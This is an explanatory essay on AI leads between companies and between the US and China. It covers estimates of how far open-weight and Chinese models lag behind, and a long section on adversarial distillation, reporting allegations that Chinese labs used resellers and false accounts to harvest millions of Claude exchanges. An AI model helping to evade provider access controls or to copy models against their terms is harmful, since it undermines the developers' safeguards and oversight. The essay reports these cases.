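# Does a shrinking AI lead give its holder a reason to accelerate or act at once?

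## The argument and its background

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead in the United States, and Moonshot AI and DeepSeek are among their closest competitors in China. The frontier consists of the most capable models that exist at a given date, released or not. A capability that one company's model has today usually appears in a competitor's model some months later. The competitor may have copied the model, hired the people who built it, stolen the work or found the same method on its own. Erosion is the shrinking of a lead by any of these routes. A follower is a developer or country behind the leader, whether it copies, does its own research or both.

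Some executives, officials and essayists argue that a company or country whose AI lead is shrinking has to keep going at full speed, because anything slower would let a rival take the lead. Others argue that it has to use the lead while it still has one. People apply this reasoning both to companies and to countries, above all the United States and China, and often switch between the two without saying so.

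### What a lead consists of

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. The leading American companies mostly keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell access to the models. Open-weight developers let anyone download the weights. Moonshot, a Beijing company, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release its weights on 27 July. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) pointed out that American regulators could not directly control that release.

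A follower without the weights can still learn from the leader's model through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* reports that the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model Fable, though Semafor's *View* noted that some experts doubted the charge.

Two common ways of measuring a lead can give different answers. The time lead is the number of months a follower takes to reach the leader's current capability. The capability gap is how many points higher the leader's model scores on some measure than the follower's does on the same date.

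In July 2026, the size and direction of the capability gap between American models and China's Kimi K3 depended on the test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute ran K3 through a simulated attack on a company network. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026). But K3 came first, ahead of Fable, on a public ranking of front-end coding, which builds the part of a website that users see.

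As for the time lead, the blogger thezvi guessed in *On Kimi K3* that the model was about six months behind the closed frontier, fewer months than before, but added that "the months are denser now". A six-month lead represents more progress when the pace is faster. Suppose a follower reproduces everything the leader does exactly six months later. If the leader doubles its pace and the follower keeps copying with the same delay, the capability gap doubles while the time lead stays at six months.

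### The premises and what they leave out

Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. The leader is ahead of its followers.
2. The lead erodes whatever the leader does.
3. Being ahead is valuable.
4. Some uses of a lead are possible only while it lasts.

The fact that a lead is shrinking does not establish what its holder should do without a further premise. The keep-moving claim is that a leader must maintain or raise its speed because its lead erodes, which follows only if speed preserves the lead. The act-now claim is that a leader must use its lead to take some large, hard-to-reverse step before the lead is gone. This claim requires the lead to be large enough to use that way.

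The claim that speed preserves the lead is hard to reconcile with the claim that the lead erodes whatever the leader does. If nothing the leader does affects the outcome, moving faster is pointless. The case for speed makes sense only on a weaker reading of the second claim, in which followers constantly reduce the lead, the leader constantly adds to it with new work, and the observed lead is the balance between the two. How much a faster leader adds is then an empirical question, as is how much of the new work reaches followers, who also have more to copy when the leader speeds up.

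The act-now claim has a different problem. The faster the lead shrinks, the more reason there is to hurry, but a lead that followers can close in months may be too small to support drastic action. Supporters have to show both that time is short and that the lead is big enough, and evidence for one tends to weaken the other. The act-now claim is also hard to combine with the claim that the leader should accelerate, because a leader that sees a deadline for acting has presumably stopped trusting speed to preserve its lead. The leader could race first and act when its lead is widest, but it would have to recognise that moment when it came.

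The value of a lead also depends on who holds it. For a company, the value is mostly commercial. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described Kimi K3 as a threat to American laboratories' pricing power and to the valuations investors had based on their technological edge. For a country, the discussion is about military power and who sets the rules. A lead of a few months could easily increase a company's sales a lot while giving an army very little advantage.

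The four premises also omit the other side's response. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis in 2025, split the case for an American race to powerful AI into four theses: that AI could give a superpower complete dominance, that it would be good for the United States to get there first, that it can do so soon enough to justify the cost, and that racing remains its best option even after rivals react. Advocates usually argue for the last and treat the others as background. He thinks the third thesis, on feasibility, is the weak one, and that if it is false, a race could leave both countries worse off than when they started, in something like a nuclear stand-off.

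### Who argues this way

The argument that the leader should keep moving is older than the current models. Mateusz's examples include two from May 2023. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned a US Senate hearing that regulation could slow American industry enough for China or someone else to progress faster, and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang insisted that "we have to make sure we move fastest on the technology". Both men worked in the AI industry and were talking about the country's position. But if one American company slows down and its American competitors do not, that company may lose its own lead, while the national lead over China may hardly change.

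The fullest version of the argument came a year later in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length work by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. He published it on 4 June 2024, according to Lawfare. He thought that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do complex knowledge work at or above human level, could arrive by 2027. He expected such systems to then take over AI research and quickly produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than any human.

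His argument about leads depends on that acceleration. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he compared a lead of one to three years in superintelligence with the American-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. He also called it plausible that in a rapid takeoff "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because months might then separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. Mateusz equates such a lead with what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough to achieve complete world domination.

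Aschenbrenner's case for racing is less straightforward than it is sometimes made out to be. "The US has a lead. We just have to keep it," he wrote, but the means he stressed most was security. The "Lock Down the Labs" section of *Situational Awareness* argues that China would stay competitive chiefly by stealing model weights and research methods. It rejects the idea that American companies could stay ahead despite leaks just by moving faster, since China might build data centres faster and take fewer precautions. Aschenbrenner was willing to accept some loss of speed in exchange for secrecy. He therefore believed that the leader's actions affect whether its lead erodes, and much of what he recommended depends on that belief.

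He makes the act-now claim in a moderate form. He wanted the United States to use its lead to enforce safety norms on other countries, and to offer China a deal once it was clear that America would win. In a footnote he goes further, predicting that there would be limited time before someone gained a permanent lead, and a strong incentive to disable rival computing clusters before then, though he does not advise doing so.

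Two years later, the forum post *situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) marked as wrong his expectation that open models would fade and leave American companies with a durable advantage. The post argued that locking down the laboratories "buys time, not denial", because near-frontier models can be downloaded after a few months. A commenter disagreed, arguing that open models were still too far behind to make an arms race less urgent.

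### The reaction to Kimi K3

David Sacks, an investor and former White House "AI czar", has made the keep-moving argument more regularly than anyone else in Washington. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, he put the American lead at three to six months, as Fox News reported in *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*. In early June 2026 he put it at six to nine months and said, "So really, every month counts," in an interview covered by Fox Business in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. These offhand television estimates are weak evidence, but taken at face value they show the lead growing over almost a year and a half in which Chinese developers were supposedly about to close it.

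Five weeks later Kimi K3 topped the front-end coding ranking. On launch day Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described the American lead as "shrinking by the month", but cautioned that early benchmarks might overstate the model's performance in real work. By the next day Axios had declared the lead erased. But Moonshot itself said that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

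Sacks responded on X on 17 July. He blamed bans on new data centres, state regulations and plans for federal approval of frontier models. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote. Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3, rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* quotes him as saying that America should return to "permissionless innovation" while addressing risks in a targeted way, "or we'll watch our lead evaporate".

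Six days later, once he had the results of the government's cyber tests, Sacks announced that the panic over Kimi had to stop. He said American frontier models were still ahead, and further ahead if one counted those the laboratories had not released. He again recommended light regulation. Someone who believes that light regulation produces speed, and that speed produces the lead, can consistently recommend it whether the lead looks threatened or safe. This means his argument depended little on the size of the lead and almost entirely on the belief about speed.

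Several of his critics attacked that belief. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy for the Chinese advance, as Constantin reported in *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* (2026). The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *An open letter to David Sacks*, agreed that China was closing the gap but denied that too much regulation was the reason, and suggested that the United States consider working with China instead. Both accepted that the lead was eroding, as did Anthropic, which wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases. In May, Anthropic had urged Washington to act at once to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The Decoder summed up that message in its headline, *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*.

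Others question whether being first matters as much as people claim. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, a 2025 summary of their *Foreign Affairs* article, Kahl and Mitre called the American lead "fragile" and put the best Chinese models only months behind. They concluded that the first mover's advantage may not be decisive, and that using AI in the economy and the armed forces matters at least as much as reaching the frontier.

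In the summer of 2026, debatearguments, a newsletter for competitive debaters, published a harsher critique. Its author supports building AI and accepts that the United States leads on most public measures, but argues that people expect too much from a small lead. The top three models come from three different laboratories and score within about three points of one another on general indices, so the author calls the contest "a photo finish being sold as a decisive edge". The author also objects that nobody explains how a six-month lead in models would stop an invasion of Taiwan.

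The same newsletter raises a more basic problem. Alarm about a shrinking lead assumes that capabilities spread quickly, but the belief that a small lead is precious assumes that whoever is ahead at the crucial moment will pull away for good. These assumptions are hard to reconcile. In reply, supporters can point to a former OpenAI research executive, cited in the newsletter, who thinks only the race to recursive self-improvement matters, meaning AI systems that build better AI systems. A follower cannot distil a model it has no access to, so a leader might pull away in private while everyone copies its public products. If so, the public rankings that set off the July alarm provide little evidence about the size of that private lead.

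### Spending the lead on safety

The four premises also allow a conclusion found in neither Sacks's posts nor the Axios headlines. If a lead is valuable, perishable and usable only while it lasts, its holder could "burn" it by slowing down for safety work and letting rivals catch up. This conclusion also needs two further assumptions: that the extra months would make AI meaningfully safer, and that followers would not undo the gain by skipping the same precautions.

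Aschenbrenner wanted a healthy lead partly so that the United States could "cash in" some of it, for example by delaying six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion or by moving a large share of its computing power to safety research. On this view, racing now lets the leader slow down later, so the plan works only if the leader does slow down at some point. In July 2026 Axios reported that chief executives were arguing they could not slow down for fear that China would catch up. Aschenbrenner thought a two-month lead leaves no margin for safety and a two-year lead leaves enough. Most of the estimates of the lead disputed that summer fell between those figures, closer to two months.

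## How long AI leads last

People use "the AI lead" to mean several things. A single company's best model usually stays in first place for a few weeks. American models as a group have been months ahead of Chinese ones since at least 2023. Closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, have also stayed months ahead of open-weight ones.

### One company over another

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Since then, the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top has been about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The second-longest stay, by OpenAI's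 o1, lasted a little over three months.

If a competitor takes first place after seven weeks, the old leader's time lead over that competitor was seven weeks at most. But the median is per model, and a model's stay at the top also ends when its own developer releases a better one. Companies therefore sometimes stay on top longer than their models do. In Epoch AI's list of successive frontier reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering), OpenAI's o1 directly follows its o1-mini, and o3-pro directly follows o3.

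Some of the changes are also too small to mean much. In scores Epoch AI published in May 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 156.6 on 19 February, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro passed it two weeks later with 157.7. Each score has an uncertainty range about ten points wide, and the two ranges overlap almost entirely. A company that loses first place by such a small margin may lose customers, but it has hardly fallen behind technically.

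### Closed models over open-weight ones

In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the best models in the world by an average of four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far and found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. They counted the time since that date as the day's lag. Epoch AI's previous estimate, which covered January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

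The estimated lag depends heavily on what counts as "not significantly better". Because ECI scores are uncertain, Edwards and Emberson recalculated the index many times on resampled benchmark results. They counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of those recalculations, a test that favours the open model. When they required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months.

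The capability gap averaged 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace a gain of 8 points takes almost seven months. This also puts four months at the low end of what Epoch's data support.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures the lag on hacking alone. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), it gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and also had it attack simulated networks. The institute then looked for an older closed model with similar results and counted the months between the two releases. The two open models were four to seven months behind. The institute's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of six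 to ten months.

UK AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download a similarly capable model and remove its safeguards. Nobody can recall weights once they are public, so this time ends when a developer in any country releases the first sufficiently capable open model.

One of the two models was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Several groups measured its lag, so it shows how much the estimate depends on the test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared it with older American models in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), published on a personal website, yaroslavvb used the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis and counted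 back to the first closed model that scored at least as high.

| Measure | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 4 months |
| Hacking benchmarks (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 4 months |
| Overall capability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | about 6 months |
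| Attacks on simulated networks (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | just under 7 months |

So estimates of the same model's lag ranged from three and a half to seven months. UK AISI treats its network result as weaker evidence than its short tasks because the network result rests on fewer tests. All of these figures measure the lag on the day GLM-5.2 came out, when it was shortest. If no better open model appears for two months, the open-weight lag grows by up to two months. Epoch's daily average includes this waiting time, unlike the release-day figures.

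### The United States over China

Every model at the frontier of the ECI since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months over that period, with a range of four to 14. The Chinese lag is different from the open-weight lag, though people often treat them as the same because many of the strongest open-weight models now come from China. Alibaba, a Chinese company, sells access to some of its Qwen models without releasing their weights, and American companies such as Meta have released open-weight models. Meta's models may be part of the reason Epoch's open-weight lag for those years is shorter than its Chinese one.

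CAISI's method comes from educational testing. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, and estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. If a model's ability is θ and a task's difficulty is δ, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds at it half the time. CAISI weights five fields equally: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then looks up when an American model first reached a given Chinese model's level.

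CAISI used this method on DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind, roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The results differed largely because CAISI and DeepSeek used different tests. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and some of them are not public. On CAISI's scale, the best American model, GPT-5.5, had more than 12 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

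CAISI is part of a government competing with China, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that it probably has a political agenda. The article contrasted CAISI's assessment that the gap was widening with the Artificial Analysis index, on which the gap had stayed roughly constant. But CAISI's next assessment, of GLM-5.2, found a shorter lag of about six months, which would be surprising from an agency trying to show that China was falling further behind.

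Axios wrote that American officials and executives took comfort in estimates of a six-to-12-month lead until Moonshot's Kimi K3 arrived in July. British and American government testers assessed K3's hacking ability but did not estimate its lag in months. They based their overall estimate on only one benchmark, so it was less certain than those for other models.

The national lead matters most to people who want to slow AI development down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI governance organization GovAI, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. On that reasoning, a lead of eight months allows twice as much slowing as a lead of four. OpenAI's lead over Google does not matter if both companies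 slow down together. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer.

### Why the figures may mislead

These lags cover only models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI warns that leading closed laboratories sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Its database lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased and gives it no score. Epoch AI also notes that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was finding software bugs for selected partners before its public release. If a leader uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, while its follower releases everything at once, the lag between release dates is three months too short. Followers may hold models back too, which would make the published lag too long, and outsiders have no good way to measure either delay.

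A follower can also train towards tests it knows about. Epoch says open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because developers of open-weight models optimise harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent on a well-known public test of fixing software bugs, against 81 for GPT-5.5. On an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

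Developers choose which benchmark results to publish. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, and scaling01 reports in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12. That is a strong showing even if Moonshot chose the tests, and K3 also came third on the Artificial Analysis index, which Moonshot does not control.

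Artificial Analysis changed that index in October 2026, moving 60 per cent of the weight to private tests or tests with hidden answers. The gap between the best model and the strongest open one went from 3 points to 12 without any model getting worse (ITHome, *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*). Not all of the increase comes from developers training towards public tests, because the new version also gives more weight to long practical tasks. The model 12 points behind, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was counted as open although Moonshot had not yet released its weights. The best models anyone could download were 26 points behind. Less than three weeks earlier, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, had put the gap between the best Chinese and American models at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record.

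Old tests also make the gap look smaller. On CAISI's three mathematics benchmarks, GLM-5.2 scored between 95 and 99 per cent, and GPT-5.5 between 96 and 100. The two models may differ a great deal on harder problems, but these tests can no longer measure the difference. On hard new tests, models from 2023 score so low that their order is mostly noise, as yaroslavvb acknowledges. This makes it difficult to follow a lag over several years with one set of tests.

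Averages can also hide differences in reliability. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed the whole attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it in six and seven of ten. These models are equal if the only measure is whether a model can complete the attack at all. But if a job needed three such attacks in a row, and the attempts were independent, a model that succeeds seven times in ten would finish the job about a third of the time, and one that succeeds once in ten would finish it about once in a thousand. Ten attempts give only rough estimates of these rates, but the difference is too large to ignore.

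Other problems make the follower look worse than it is. UK AISI did not tune its set-up to get the most out of the open models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. People who test open models through outside hosting companies may get a degraded version, a possibility the LessWrong post also raises. CAISI switched off some safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers can't do that. So for a hacker without special access, the best closed models have a smaller practical advantage over a downloaded model than the scores suggest.

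Price also matters, because testers usually give every model the same allowance of text rather than the same budget. UK AISI's full-length attack runs cost about $85 each with Claude Opus 4.5. UK AISI estimated that the same amount of text from DeepSeek V4 Pro would cost $1.19, so about 70 DeepSeek attempts would cost as much as one Claude attempt. Extra attempts help a lot if a model succeeds occasionally, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

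### Whether the lags are shrinking

The large drop in how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones came before 2025. An open model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of the private benchmark WeirdML. DeepSeek V3 matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o came out.

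That catching up was partly due to the leaders. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* points out that the frontier had risen little above GPT-4 in that period because American laboratories were making GPT-4 cheaper and faster rather than smarter. OpenAI was also working on reasoning models, and by the time DeepSeek matched GPT-4o, OpenAI had already released o1-preview, which reopened the gap. DeepSeek's first strong reasoning model followed four months later but did not fully catch up. The lag therefore changes unevenly, shrinking while the leaders improve an existing kind of model and growing when they find a new one.

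Since then, Epoch's open-weight figure has risen from three months to four. That increase is smaller than the two months added by a change in the statistical rule, so the gap is better described as "roughly steady" than "growing". A Mozilla report in September 2026 also put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

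UK AISI's estimates of how far open models lag in hacking ability shrank from six to ten months in 2025 to four to seven in mid-2026. Alexander Barry of Epoch later put GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. He used a different scale from UK AISI's, so his estimate does not clearly show that the lag has grown again. Growth would be plausible, because in April 2026 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. The institute warned that its earlier lag estimates did not predict how soon open models would repeat those jumps.

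Estimates of the United States' lead over China disagree even about whether it is shrinking or growing. *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios, 2026) cites Stanford's AI Index Report as suggesting that Chinese models had largely erased the American advantage in quality over the past year. CAISI's two estimates of the lead for 2026 were eight months and about six, both within the range that Epoch has found since 2023. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. That is a projection, and nobody has measured such a lag yet.

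Sources also disagree about why the lag stays so short. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. In *GLM-5.3*, Interconnects agrees that American companies have far more resources and still cannot widen their lead, but does not think this extraction (distillation) is the major factor.

None of the measured lags is heading towards zero. Qian observes that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind, yet people keep describing China as "catching up". A follower that stays six months behind from one year to the next is not catching up. When progress speeds up, a lag of the same length covers more of it. Epoch AI found that reasoning models moved the frontier up by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. A four-month lag amounts to nearly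 five points at the faster rate and two at the slower.

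## Copying a leader through its model's outputs

When a company sells access to its best model, competitors can train their own models on its answers, which is called distillation. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that the money American companies spend on guarding their model weights does nothing to stop it. Researchers who use distillation themselves agree that it helps, but some doubt that Chinese companies depend on it as heavily as many people claim.

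### How it works

The follower writes prompts, usually aimed at one skill such as fixing software bugs, and sends them to the stronger model, the teacher. It collects the answers and, if it can get them, the reasoning steps behind them. It then removes duplicates and wrong answers and trains its own model, the student, on the rest. Such a dataset has usually held about a million prompts, according to *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* by Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI. Lambert thinks good prompts are now often harder to get than good answers.

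Suppose the teacher's answer to a prompt x is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) y₁, y₂ and so on. Training adjusts the student's weights θ to make this sum as small as possible:

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ).

The student receives the prompt and the answer so far, and training raises the probability it gives to the teacher's next token. The technique that researchers named distillation in 2015 gave the student more information, because the student learned to match the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token. Companies that sell access to their models don't expose the information this requires, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains, so an outsider has to work from the text the teacher produces.

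Developers then turn to reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts problems that a program can check and training favours the attempts that succeed. DeepSeek's researchers set out one version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), their paper on the reasoning model R1. The student answers each question 16 times, and an attempt with reward rᵢ counts in training according to

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards).

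If all 16 attempts fail, the rewards are identical and the student learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time has about a 15 per cent chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, while a model that solves it 10 per cent of the time has about an 81 per cent chance. Examples from a teacher are a cheap way to raise a very low starting rate, which is the main use for them that Beren (2026) describes in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*.

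From there the student has to learn from its own attempts. According to Interconnects, generating them takes most of the computing power that reinforcement learning needs, and another model's attempts can't replace them. So the follower still needs a lot of chips. A teacher can also grade the student's attempts, which CNAS considers valuable for tasks that are hard to check, such as converting a whole program to another language. Lambert doubts that grading adds much, and thinks the strongest models cost too much for Chinese companies to use as graders.

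### What the student picks up

DeepSeek provided a clear public example when it distilled R1 into smaller Qwen and Llama models and released them. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that two of these models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, beat OpenAI's o1-mini on maths and coding tasks. The distilled models also did better than the same small models trained with reinforcement learning instead. But DeepSeek owned R1 and could use as much of its reasoning as it liked, and the smaller models were already capable before distillation.

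R1's history shows how far a developer can get without those examples. DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero from its base model, using only reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's score on AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. Its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1 with thousands of worked examples and several further rounds of training. R1 scored 79.8 per cent, only 1.9 points higher, so on these problems the extra work mainly improved how the answers were presented.

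Habits of phrasing transfer especially easily. Lambert says this is why some Chinese models' outputs identify them as Claude, Anthropic's model. He expects distillation to help most when a model moves into a new field, such as the one tested by a physics benchmark on which American laboratories are far ahead. Even then, he says, a follower has "A TON of work" left before its model performs like GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

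A student also has little to copy on tasks the teacher refuses. thezvi passed on reports that K3 was oddly weak at finding security flaws, given how good it was at ordinary coding. One suggested explanation was that Fable refuses such tasks, so Moonshot would have had few examples to train on. Others suspected that Moonshot had left hacking out of its training data, or that K3 was simply worse at complex reasoning than its benchmark scores implied.

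A better teacher also doesn't always produce a better student. Interconnects mentions many cases in which some teachers' answers unexpectedly made the student worse. Lambert adds that the best teacher is often a smaller model that nobody would have picked.

Most of a model's general knowledge comes from pre-training, the first stage, in which it learns to predict text from much of the public internet. Developers can include a teacher's answers in this stage too, but they still need huge amounts of other text and computing power. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, more than any earlier open model, and thezvi thinks its size explains many of its gains. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt put K3 about eight months behind, mainly because of the quality of its pre-training. thezvi judged the later stages of its training to be closer to the frontier, partly because of distillation. This is what one would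 expect if copying helps a follower mostly in the stages after pre-training.

### The accusations

Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes this authorised use from adversarial distillation. The dispute is about Chinese companies training on the outputs of American models whose terms of service forbid it.

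In January 2025, soon after R1 came out, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting reasoning that OpenAI's models normally hide. Later that year a House committee found it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to create R1, according to testimony by Mahmood (2026). R1-Zero is evidence that DeepSeek could have built a reasoning model without OpenAI's reasoning, but it doesn't refute the accusation, because DeepSeek may have trained the underlying base model on the outputs of American models.

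In February 2026 OpenAI complained to American lawmakers about "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on its work, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giants accuse Chinese rivals of mass data theft* (2026). On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it alleges that the companies got around this with resellers and false accounts. MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. If so, copying can begin to erode a lead almost as soon as a model goes on sale.

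Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House's science and technology office, issued a memo on 23 April about "industrial-scale campaigns" based mainly in China. According to ASIS International, he warned that distillation could let foreign companies release far cheaper products that seem to match American ones on certain tests. A day earlier, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) had told a Senate committee that the American companies considered the copying a breach of contract because it violated their terms of service.

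The strongest official accusation came on 8 September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of running these campaigns, and thought the Chinese government probably knew. They called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development, but did not estimate how much worse the models would be without it.

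Some details in the advisory are also hard to follow. It lists GPT-5 among the models from which DeepSeek took data to train V3 and R1, but V3 and R1 were both out by January 2025, and GPT-5 didn't appear until that August. The agencies may have meant later revisions of V3 and R1, though they don't say so. They also say that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3, given the timing, while thezvi thinks K3 probably did learn from it.

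Anthropic published its own findings that month in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Anthropic named seven laboratories: Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. Only one of the distillation cases involved Fable or a model of the related Mythos class. Infobae reports that Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking ability, gave up and moved to an older Claude model. If that was the one case, Anthropic did not itself report that Moonshot copied Fable.

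The table shows Anthropic's counts, including those in its separate accusation against Alibaba in June, which Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* covered.

| Disclosure | Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | not stated | over 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | not stated | over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | not stated | over 13 million |
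| June 2026 | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| September 2026 | Z.ai | June to July | over 3.4 million |

*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October by SCSP, another think tank, puts the total for the February and June disclosures at 44.8 million or more. It cautions that these are the provider's allegations, which nobody has independently verified.

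The counts are a poor guide to how much training data the companies got. One long coding task can take many exchanges, and Alibaba allegedly also used Claude for ordinary engineering work. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are about 150 times the number of prompts in the datasets Lambert describes, so most of them probably did not become separate training examples. ThePrint reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly sent their own customers' conversations to Claude and trained on its responses. That would at least have given them realistic prompts.

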